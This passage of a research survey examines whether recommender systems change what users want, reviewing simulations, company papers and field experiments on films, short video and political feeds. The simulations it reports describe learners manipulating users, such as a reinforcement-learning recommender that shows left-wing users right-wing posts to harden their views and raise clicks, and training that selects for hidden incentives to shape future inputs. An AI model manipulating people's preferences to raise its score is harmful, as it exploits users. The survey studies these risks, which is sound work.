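each time the item appears. If $k = 0.1$ and $m = 0$, an interest of 1 grows to about 6.7 after twenty showings and keeps growing. If $k = -0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, interest settles at 2 wherever it starts. So the theory predicts runaway tastes for people whose interest feeds on itself and stable tastes for people who tire of things or have other things to do. The tilt model is of the stable kind. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can speed up or slow down the process, but that whether it happens at all depends on the user.

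They also simulated a user of the runaway kind with 100 items, five of them shown at each of 5,000 steps. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Even random selection moved interests to extremes, though much more slowly. Interests drifted fastest under a recommender that was given the rate at which interest in each item would change and always picked the items with the highest rates. In this model, that recommender also gets the most clicks in the long run, so a recommender that plans ahead to maximize clicks would have an incentive to change the user's interests.

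The best remedies in the simulation were continual random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to keep appearing forever. The constant addition of videos on real platforms probably helps less than it seems, because an "item" in this theory can also be a category, and new clips of politicians arguing all belong to an existing category.

A recommender can reverse how preferences form even if the change is a side effect, much as in reallyeli's reply to Freitas-Groff. If a feed shows whatever holds people's attention, and their tastes adapt to what they see, their wants come to serve the system's objective even though nothing in the system was aimed at changing them.

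### Keeping whatever scores better

Selection requires a second process on top of ordinary training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran small experiments to show how this selection works. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm causes, such as when a recommender makes its users easier to predict. The incentive to cause a shift is hidden if the shift would raise the algorithm's score but the algorithm, as trained, behaves as though it would not.

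Their unit tests are tasks so simple that a learner will almost certainly exploit the incentive if its training reveals it. In one of them a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round. But having cooperated in the last round adds a full point, so a program that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained programs to maximize reward in the present round only, which should make them defect. Cooperation is therefore a warning sign that a program is giving up reward now to create better conditions later. A recommender would do the same if it gave up clicks today to make a user more profitable next month.

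Learners trained in the ordinary way passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learning system. It trains many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With this addition, many of the learners cooperated. Each was still training only for the present round, but those that happened to cooperate tended to be in a better position when they were scored, so they were copied. Cooperation was more likely with larger populations and more frequent copying.

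In a supervised version of the test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. However, if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variability in the next round. The ordinary learner again made the best guesses for the current round, while adding the outer process led to guesses that made later rounds easier to predict.

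Short-sighted training removes the incentive to plan, but it doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs, even with no outer process. It was set to ignore the future, yet it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A program that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation appears in its data alongside good rewards, and the method attributes the benefit of the previous action to the present one.

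On a platform, the outer process is the company's A/B testing. If a version of the ranking scores well partly because it has changed its users, the engineers keep it, whether or not they know why it scored well. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the ordinary cycle of training, retraining and tuning might favour long-term manipulation even in systems built to predict short-term responses.

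There is good evidence that companies work this way, but not that doing so has changed anyone's tastes. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a design for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The company judged the design in live tests by how long people used the app. Usage time rose, and the company deployed the design to hundreds of millions of users. Such a test can't show whether people spent more time on the app because it served their existing tastes better or because it changed those tastes.

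Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommendation. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked what they saw. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the make-up of the audience changed faster. A change in the audience is easy to mistake for a change in users' interests. If a feed drives away moderate users and keeps extreme ones, the average user becomes more extreme even though no individual has changed.

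The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any improvement a learner makes to its surroundings benefits a competitor instead. On a platform, this would presumably mean reassigning users among the test versions so often that no version benefits from its effect on them. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level, although cooperation still reached up to 20% in some cases when populations were small and copying was frequent. It did not work well in the news simulation.

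Companies run long tests with fixed groups of users because short tests favor clickbait, while long ones give annoyed users time to leave. But in these long tests, a version of the recommender can also score better because it has changed what its users want.

### Changing the user now for clicks later

Planning requires long-horizon optimisation, in which the system maximises a sum such as

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

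where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next response matters. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for learning to raise such a sum by trial and error.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explain how the incentive to change users' interests arises. A recommendation can change a user's interests, her interests affect what she clicks later, and later clicks count as reward. Any system that maximises total reward can therefore gain by changing her interests, provided it can move them in a direction that increases reward. They say that a recommender exploits this if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This test is useful in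 principle, but nobody can run it on a real platform, because the comparison system would have to be trained on users whose preferences are unaffected by recommendations.

In the simulation, the system recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. The crucial assumption is that each right-wing post shown to a left-wing user raises, on average, her chance of clicking left-wing posts afterwards, up to a ceiling of 75%. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, but not to centrists.

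The system learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts to identify their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. For the remaining half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and showed centrists mostly what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with simulated users who were not part of its training.

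Showing a strong left user opposing posts can increase her total clicks. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each right-wing post raises her chance of clicking on a left-wing post by a tenth. Thirty left-wing posts at her starting rate would bring 12 clicks. Seven right-wing posts would bring only 0.7 clicks but would raise her rate to the ceiling, so the remaining 23 left-wing posts would bring about 17, making the total about 18. A system that maximized only the chance of the next click would never show her the first right-wing post.

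Kasirzadeh and Evans based the hardening rule on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarisation, and they say they greatly simplified it. The hardening never wears off within a run, and nothing outside the feed affects the user. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so the simulation can't show whether a user has learned something or come to want something else.

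A cruder strategy, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whatever had done best, earned a similar number of clicks to the manipulative one. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the finding more worrying, because the system kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a milder one would have done about as well. The result could equally suggest that deliberate tampering adds little. Both readings are uncertain because the random phase includes some opposing posts, which harden users' views by accident.

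All of these simulations assume users whose tastes recommendations can change. They show that a learner could find and exploit such users, but they are not evidence that any deployed system has done so. Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift in their news simulation occurs because they designed it that way. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), went further and rewarded the system for changing people's political beliefs. Sparr states that the thesis does not try to prove that such tampering is occurring, or even that it is possible with current methods.

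### What companies say they train for

Companies have published a fair amount about long-horizon learning, and some use it. A well-documented early case is a Facebook system that decides whether to send a notification to someone's phone. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains that Facebook had been predicting whether people would click a notification or interact meaningfully because of it, which missed the long-term value of sending one. The replacement estimates the long-run value of sending and of dropping each notification, and sends it if sending is better by a large enough margin. It is rewarded for people's activity on Facebook and penalised for each notification sent. The company retrained it daily on the behaviour of people who had received its notifications, and activity rose significantly. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several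 weeks of data at a time.

Before engineers apply reinforcement learning, a tool in the same software checks whether their problem suits it. One check looks for a recorded fact that the system's actions change and that also predicts reward. If there is none, a simpler method is enough. This requirement is close to the condition for a planning incentive, but the recorded fact need not be a preference. It could be how many notifications someone has already had that day. The system also chooses only whether to notify people, so its most direct influence is presumably on how often they feel like opening Facebook rather than their taste in music or politics.

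*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls Horizon the clearest public account of the machinery that such systems need, but warns that a method that works in a simulator is still far from one that runs on a live product. In work published in 2019, YouTube's engineers instead used a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE to train a recommender on logs of what earlier versions had shown people. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends this kind of training to the reward from a whole session. Because the logs come from an older system, the method gives more weight to choices that the new system would make more often than the old one did. A system trained this way could discover a way of changing people that increases its reward only if earlier systems had already happened to use parts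 of it.

Kuaishou has gone furthest towards training directly on whether people come back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained to minimise the total time between a user's future visits to the app. Each visit counts for 95% as much as the one before, so the training goal covers the equivalent of about 20 visits, or a matter of days for someone who opens the app several times a day. Kuaishou launched the system fully. Compared with the older method, it raised the frequency of app opens by 0.45%, the number of daily users by 0.2% and next-day return by 0.053%.

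This system meets the main condition for planning, since a change in the user that brings her back sooner raises its score. But it controls only eight weights, which decide how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and so on count towards the ranking for a given request. It doesn't choose individual videos, so it could learn that some users return sooner if the feed leans towards long videos, but it could hardly work out a series of particular videos that would turn someone into a baker. The older method that it beat, which Cai and colleagues describe as widely used, is a very pure form of selection, since it tries many settings of the ranking weights and keeps the best.

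*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a later Kuaishou system that extends the idea by maximising the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a video maker. On the short-video feed, it raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. This may be the published objective closest to rewarding a change in what someone wants, because attachment to a particular video maker is a want, and the system receives more reward as that attachment deepens. But the system may also just be introducing people to video makers they were always going to like. In March 2026, *SaFRO* reported a new method for Kuaishou's search and used several earlier retention-trained systems as standard baselines.

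Other companies pursue long-term results without planning over a sequence. Pinterest, where people save pictures, trained a model to predict whether they would return to the ones they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited pictures rose by around 1% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also trains on later signs of value, and avoids REINFORCE-style training, which is often hard to run across a product. Training a model to predict delayed responses gives credit to any item that brings people back a week later, whether the item suited their taste or changed it. The distinction between next-click training and planning is therefore less sharp than the theory suggests.

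Some recent systems optimize only for the immediate response. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a system that tries several still images for each video and favours those that do best. It doesn't yet adapt the image to the viewer. Newer architectures don't necessarily optimize for longer-term responses either. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) presents a generative model that accounts for when during a video people like or share it. In month-long live tests, the model raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.16%, equivalent to about a million more daily users. The company therefore uses retention at least to judge the design, which is enough to select for designs that increase it.

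Carroll, Chan and colleagues see some irony in the move towards long-term objectives, which was made partly to reduce clickbait. Under a long-term objective, a system scores worse if users are annoyed later, so it has less incentive to trick them into clicking now. But its score also depends more on what users will want in the future, which gives it more incentive to influence their preferences.

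### Would the gain show above the noise?

Freitas-Groff objected that noise and the larger gain from matching people's existing tastes would hide any gain from changing them. The simulation of political posts supports his objection if the effects are small. With the same starting figures, a single opposing post is worth showing only if it raises the user's later click rate by more than about 2.6%. Below that, the best plan is to show her what she already likes. The threshold falls as the horizon lengthens, to about 0.25% over 300 posts, but only if the effect lasts that long. A system would have little to gain from changing users' tastes if its horizon were short or if those tastes soon drifted back.

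Noise is a serious obstacle to planning in particular, because the system has to work out which of many recommendations from days earlier made someone come back. Cai and colleagues list this among their main difficulties, because news and social events affect whether people return, weekends differ from weekdays, and the reward arrives hours or days late. They left one well-known reinforcement-learning method out of their live test because its training was unstable.

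Noise matters much less when a company is choosing between versions of a recommender, because it compares groups of users and doesn't have to explain individuals. If half the users in each of two groups of 12 million return on a given day, chance typically changes the gap between them by only about 0.02 percentage points. Kuaishou's engineers treat a 0.01% improvement in retention as statistically significant. An effect far too small to notice in any one person can therefore determine which version the company keeps.

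Selection could still favor recommenders that change what people want, even though matching brings the larger gain. Matching explains most of the difference between a good recommender and a random one, but companies choose between two good recommenders, and the published differences in retention are often a fraction of a percent. A slight change in users could decide a comparison that close. Faster loading or a better mix of videos could also decide it, and there are many more ways to improve a score without changing anyone than by changing them. Short tests also limit how much selection can favor changing users if tastes move as slowly as in the tilt model.

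Planning beyond the next response can bring larger gains than these. In a test on 40 million users of a video-streaming platform, *RecoMind* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced 8.85% more watches than a policy that maximised only the next response. But the system planned only within a single session, so much of the benefit could have come from ordering videos well and not tiring people out, rather than from changing what they wanted.

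The objection does not apply to side effects. If exposure changes taste, it does so whether or not the system gains from the change and whether or not anyone could detect that gain. Freitas-Groff's argument is therefore strongest against the route Russell described and weakest against side effects, which require the least of the system.

Outsiders can't easily check which routes operate. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that most platforms keep their systems private, and that a company that found manipulation in its own product would have good reason not to publish it. The results companies publish from live systems are mostly watch time, clicks, visits and retention. These would rise if a recommender got better at serving people's existing tastes, but also if it changed those tastes to make them easier to serve. Experiments would have to measure the tastes themselves to tell which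 had happened.

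## New tastes or better discovery of old ones

A woman who never used to watch baking videos now watches five a week, and her feed began offering them in March. At least four things could explain this. The videos may have become easier to reach, so that she watches them as she would watch anything at the top of the screen. She may have learned something, for instance that a baker she already admired has a channel. She may have tried baking videos for the first time and enjoyed them, as she would have at any point in the past ten years. Or repeated viewing may have given her a taste she would not otherwise have acquired. Only the last is an induced preference shift, but the viewing log looks the same in all four cases.

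Evidence from outside the log can separate some of them:

| Cause | Similar videos the feed never offered | Choices off the platform | After the recommendations stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier access | No change | No change | Viewing drops at once |
| New information | Little change, unless the facts carry over | She looks for what she has heard of | Lasts while she remembers |
| A taste finally found | She wants them | She seeks them out | Lasts |
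| A changed taste | She wants them | She seeks them out | Lasts, or fades slowly |

The bottom two rows are nearly identical, and this is the main difficulty. An effect that outlasts the recommendations shows that something about her has changed, but the change may only be that she found out what she already liked.

To tell a new taste from a newly discovered one, a researcher needs to know how the user would have responded to a fair trial before the feed reached her. One test would be to have everyone watch and rate some baking videos, then give a random half of them a feed full of baking. Both halves would have had a chance to discover the taste at the start. If the baking half rated new baking videos higher than the other half did, months after everyone's feed had been reset, their taste had probably changed. Some cases would still be unclear, because someone who starts to like olives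 at the tenth olive could be said to have either discovered a taste or acquired one. It seems reasonable to call it discovery if a first trial is enough, and change if it takes repetition.

Experiments on films, videos and music each separate some of the ways recommendations can affect what people choose. Most distinguish the effect of access from the effect of information much better than they distinguish discovering an existing taste from changing it.

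### Exposure and information on MovieLens

MovieLens is a non-commercial website where people rate films and get recommendations for other films. A university research group has run it since 1997. It doesn't stream films or link to services that do, so recommending a film doesn't make it easier to watch. This makes the site a good place to study recommendations.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, took the 750 unseen films that the site rated most promising for each user and split them into three sets of 250. They went down the ranking three films at a time and randomly assigned one to each set, so all three sets suited the user equally well. The site did nothing with the control films. The "exposure-only" films appeared in a survey that showed the title and poster and asked the user what rating she expected to give and how sure she was. Films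 in the last set could appear both in the survey and among the eight "top picks" on her home page, with the site's prediction of her rating. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users.

Among the groups of three in which the site had shown at least one film, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Asking about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.8, bringing the total to 3.2%. Reminding people that a film exists therefore did little, while recommending it more than doubled the chance that they watched it. These figures use the stricter of two measures of viewing. Under the looser one, which counts any new rating as a viewing, the survey alone added 1.1 points and the recommendation another 1.3. One reason to prefer the stricter measure is that the survey may have prompted people to rate films they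 had seen years earlier.

Aridor and colleagues attribute the extra effect of recommendation to information. People were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. A recommendation also made them more likely to open the page with a film's trailer, cast and synopsis, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, while the survey did not. On average, a recommendation did not make people more certain about a film or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It did both when they had been very unsure about the film, but even at maximum uncertainty, certainty rose by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expected rating moved only about 0.06 of a star closer to the prediction. The true effect may be larger, because the comparison excludes anyone whom a recommendation persuaded to watch the film.

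*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, again concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users. But part of the effect it attributes to information may come from prominence. The survey showed only a title and poster, while a top pick appeared on the home page with a predicted rating and a link to more.

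The experiment provides little evidence about changes in taste, because it compares films within the same person. If the recommendations had made someone fonder of westerns, she would have watched more westerns from all three sets, and the comparison between sets would have missed the change. The theory behind the experiment also treats each person's taste as fixed but unknown to her. However, watching a film made people less uncertain about similar films, while a recommendation alone did not. This favours discovery, because people seem to have learned about their tastes by trying things.

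### Two experiments at Netflix

Netflix makes money from what people watch, and it can run much larger experiments. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, the company assigned about a million users to each of eight groups. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows or films, and fewer from outside it. The researchers used the results to check a statistical model of viewing they had already fitted to data on about two million American users and 7,000 titles. When some titles became less prominent, the model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch.

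The model then helps to explain why people watch what Netflix recommends to them. It compares two chances of watching a title: that of the users who get the recommendation, and that of an average user who doesn't. The gap has three parts:

- *Selection* (51.3%): the users whom Netflix picks were more likely to watch the title anyway.
- *Exposure* (6.8%): a recommendation makes even an average user more likely to watch.
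- *Targeting* (41.9%): the users whom Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would.

Exposure to a recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of watching. That increase is a small share of the large gap between an average user who gets no recommendation and a user Netflix picks to receive one. If the average user's chance starts at 1% (an invented figure), a recommendation raises it to 3%. The published shares then imply that the users Netflix picks would have a chance of about 16% without the recommendation and 30% with it.

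The 16% may include tastes that Netflix helped create, because the model infers a user's preferences from everything she has watched, including what earlier recommendations led her to watch. The researchers acknowledge the old problem of telling whether past choices cause later ones or a stable taste causes both. They chose to track how preferences change over time and did not try to separate the two explanations. If Netflix had given someone a taste for Korean thrillers in 2019, the decomposition would count that taste as selection in 2025. It can therefore show how much a recommendation adds today, but not whether a breach happened earlier.

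*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second experiment, which involved 8.5 million users, better recommendations increased total viewing and made users rely on recommendations more. Viewing also moved from the biggest hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles, while viewing of the most obscure ones changed very little.

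Discovery would produce this pattern. Nearly everyone has heard of the hits, so recommending them adds little. A moderately popular title appeals strongly to a minority, many of whom don't know it exists. The earlier Netflix study likewise found that targeting helped such titles most. But a recommender that cultivated new tastes for these titles would also move viewing towards them, and viewing figures can't show which happened. The growing reliance on recommendations matters in either case, because the more often people choose from them, the more of their future experience they leave to the system.

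### The campaign that told people to go to bed

The sleep-reminder experiment is the clearest case of a recommender apparently finding a taste it had missed. A Chinese app with over 400 million daily users ran it in spring 2022, using clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, from 28 celebrities. The app boosted the clips at night for a random 10% of users and stopped once one had appeared in a user's feed. Each of these users therefore got at most one boosted clip, while the app serves the average user about 400 videos a day.

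Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% on average across the whole treated group, though only 18.5% of that group received a clip, against 2.3% of the comparison group. If the clips account for the whole difference, half a minute of video had a very large effect on the people who received it because of the boost: they spent 13.5% more time on the app overall and 93% more late at night.

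The effects also outlasted the campaign. In weekly estimates, the effect on late-night use fell from 13.8% in the campaign week to 3.6% eight weeks later. Total use stayed up by around 1% for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. Two checks gave the expected results: users who never opened the app late at night did not change their behaviour, and users did not watch more live broadcasts, which the boost did not affect.

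Luo and colleagues call this the discovery of latent demand, meaning existing demand that the system had not detected. In their account, some users had seen so little celebrity content that their occasional responses to it were too weak a signal to change the system's estimate of their tastes until the boost strengthened it.

The feeds changed in a way that fits this. Games' share of recommendations rose nearly 4% above its usual level and anime's rose more than 2%, while books' fell more than 2%. The categories that gained most were generally those that had already tended to appear in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. Users also watched a larger fraction of what the feed offered in almost every category, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the system choosing better videos within each category.

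The researchers considered several explanations in which the users themselves had changed. If the clips had merely been persuasive or new, the effect should have faded quickly and been limited to content close to the clips. If they had worked as advertisements for celebrities, interest should have risen mainly in categories related to celebrities, but it did not. The clips may also have made people feel warmer towards the platform as a whole. The researchers say they "cannot fully exclude" this, although it would be odd for such a feeling not to extend to live broadcasts.

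The data nearly rule out a newly formed taste as the explanation for the first response, since it is hard to believe that one short clip gave anyone a new taste. They don't rule it out for the following weeks. The changed feeds went on showing people more games and anime for two months, and some people may have grown fonder of both by watching. That would have led them to watch more of what the feed offered, as people did. The researchers' model assumes that each user's underlying preference stays the same, so within the model any lasting effect has to come from the system catching up with that preference. Resetting the feeds of half the treated users after the campaign would have tested that assumption, and asking people what they liked would also have helped.

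Some of the results also do not fit the discovery account well. If the hidden demand was for celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most, but their share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% in the campaign week and 0.6% afterwards, much less than the share of games. The theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates show this pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

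Discovery still seems the best explanation of how the late-night effect began. The effect then shrank by about three quarters in eight weeks, which is some evidence against the runaway tastes that Jiang and colleagues modelled, where such a push would have reinforced itself. Part of the decline could be an artefact, because the system pools data across users, and what it learned from the treated group may have changed everyone else's feed too.

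### False ratings

Viewing time is an indirect measure of how much people like something, but laboratory researchers have asked people directly. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, reports three experiments, the first two on television programmes. In the first, people watched an episode after seeing what looked like the system's prediction of their own rating, but was in fact an arbitrary 4.5 or 1.5 stars. They rated the episode immediately afterwards, and their ratings moved towards the number they had seen.

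The effect grew in proportion to the distortion. It also depended on how reliable people believed the system to be, so their memory of the number can't fully explain it. Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, says in Emory Business's *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* that the bias appears even when the predictions are "completely made up and random".

The 2013 paper's title refers to preferences, but its experiments measured what people reported. People may have enjoyed the episode more because they expected to, or they may have enjoyed it equally and used the displayed number as a guide when rating it. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a follow-up by the same team (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues), suggests both effects play a part. It found that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias but did not remove it, and that part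 of the bias arises because the prediction and the viewer's answer use matching scales. That part probably has more to do with how people fill in the form than with how much they enjoy the programme.

Later work by other researchers shows that an anchor, a starting value that pulls people's answers towards it, can shift ratings when there is nothing to enjoy. In *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) gave 246 people an online task that involved no product. In the rating conditions, participants saw a range on a slider, knew that the "true quality" lay somewhere inside it, and earned more the closer their rating was to it. Their best strategy was always to choose the middle of the range. A suggested rating at the very top of the slider made them rate too high, although they could see that it lay outside the range. A suggestion at the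 very bottom had no effect.

The anchor can therefore change what people report, at least upwards, without changing their tastes. But the task differs too much from rating a television programme to show how much of the 2013 result came from this effect. *Assimilation and Contrast* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that people sometimes shift towards the displayed rating (assimilation) and sometimes away from it (contrast).

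None of this shows that the effect lasts, since participants in the two television experiments gave their ratings straight after watching. A music experiment from the same year, *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), gives some reason to doubt that it does. Participants saw musical artists together with a reason for the suggestion, such as how many of their friends liked the artist. The reason affected how likely they said they were to listen. When they listened to the music a few days later, the kind of reason they had seen made no significant difference to their ratings. Their ratings before and after listening were only weakly correlated (0.17). The experiment tested explanations rather than false predictions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can adopt an expectation from a recommender and then drop it when they hear the music.

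Even a bias that affects only the ratings people report can distort later recommendations. If a recommender predicts 4.5 stars for an episode that someone would otherwise have given 3, and she then gives it 4, the prediction looks nearly right. The system trains on the 4 and will probably recommend similar programmes.

### Tastes that nobody finds

A feed can also leave people worse off without changing what they would enjoy. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a person whose tastes never change but who has to learn them from experience. Each time she consumes something, her enjoyment is

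$$u_t = \alpha + x_t \cdot \beta + \varepsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ lists how much of each good she had, $\beta$ lists how much she truly likes each one, $\alpha$ is a known baseline and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, such as a bad mood. She doesn't know $\beta$. She estimates it from everything she has tried so far, much as a statistician fits a regression, and revises the estimate when she enjoys something more or less than she expected.

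Her estimates approach the truth only if her experiences keep varying in every respect. If a feed stops including folk music, she never finds out whether she likes it, however many other songs she hears.

A less obvious failure can occur when goods always come together. Suppose she overrates comedy by two points and underrates history by two, and her feed always gives her equal amounts of both. The errors cancel, so every evening is about as enjoyable as she expected and she has no reason to correct either belief. Della Lena and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by selling her the mixture indefinitely while she stays wrong about both genres.

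They also show how fast she can learn at best. With $n$ kinds of goods and $t$ experiences of equal size, the average squared error in her estimates is at least

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{t}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Twice as many kinds of goods therefore require twice as many experiences for the same accuracy. She reaches this limit by trying goods one at a time and equally often. A provider that knows nothing about her tastes can slow her down most by repeating the combinations that already dominate her history, which resembles the well-documented tendency of recommenders to favour what is already popular. Giving her what her history contains least speeds up her learning the most.

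Real people don't run regressions, and somebody who sees 400 videos a day has plenty of experiences, though they may lack variety. The sleep-reminder experiment suggests how the problem could sustain itself. The system there had too little evidence about its users, while the user in the model has too little evidence about herself. Both can happen at once, so that the system doesn't offer her folk music because she never plays it, and she never plays it because she hasn't heard any. A survey would not reveal the problem, because she would sincerely say that folk music isn't for her.

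According to the Netflix research, returning to the kind of algorithm the company used ten years earlier would raise a standard index of viewing concentration by an estimated 37.5%, so newer personalisation appears to have made viewing less concentrated on popular titles. But the index combines all users, so each of them could still be watching a narrow selection, as long as the selections differ.

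Whether undiscovered tastes count as a reversal depends on what it means to want something. The feed hasn't changed the woman's underlying tastes, but it may largely determine what she would ask for tomorrow, because she can only ask for things she knows about. This harm is easier to undo than a changed taste, since she only needs the chance to try more things.

### Which grades of influence these experiments support

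Feedback is well established for choices and expectations. It is likely but unproven for wants, because the strongest results, from MovieLens, Netflix and the sleep campaign, can all be explained without a change in tastes.

By the Netflix model's estimate, filling the recommendation slots at random would reduce viewing by 16%. That is a large loss for a company, but it suggests that most of the impulse to watch something doesn't depend on personalised recommendations. The model takes people's present tastes as given, so it can't show what formed them.

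There is evidence that platforms steer what people see and how long they watch. The platform in the sleep experiment depends on keeping people on the app, and a campaign meant to get them off it increased their use instead. This would count as steering what users want only if they had come to want something new, and the simplest reading of the experiment is that they were acting on wants they already had.

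Persistence has the weakest support. The longest effect lasted about eight weeks and was shrinking, and the recommender that had learned from the campaign was still choosing the videos throughout. No experimenter removed the recommender and checked months later what people liked.

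## Experiments on political opinion

Researchers have come closer to removing the recommender in politics than they have with films or music. In several large experiments, they took people off a ranked feed for weeks, or put them onto one, and then asked them questions. Most of the questions were about opinions rather than tastes, though. An opinion can be mistaken in a way that a liking for baking videos can't, since someone who decides that inflation is the country's worst problem may have learned something true about prices or believed something false.

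Political opinions are still relevant because some of them are close to wants. A voter who ranks immigration above health care is partly saying what she wants the government to do, and coldness towards supporters of the other party is a kind of dislike. Russell's claim that feeds were changing people was also about politics. But political feeds carry news as well as argument, so separating what people have learned from what they have come to want is even harder than with films.

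The effects are small, and researchers usually report them in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

In autumn 2020, during the US election campaign, academics working with Meta gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these people spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Yet their political knowledge, how far apart they stood on issues, and their affective polarisation,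 which means hostility towards the opposing party, did not change significantly over three months. The sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

Other experiments from the same collaboration gave similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. In another experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. According to a summary by Scimex, a science news service, this cut political news by more than half and reduced people's knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect their political attitudes. These experiments measured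 effects over only a few months.

Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, many of them meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the ranked feed while Guess and colleagues were using it as their control. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Much of the apparent advantage of ranking may therefore have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew.

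Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the researchers stood by their methods and results, and pointed out that they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Outsiders can't determine how much the 63 changes mattered, because the public has descriptions of only 12 of them, from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Meta had ended some of those 12 by early December, before the experiment was over.

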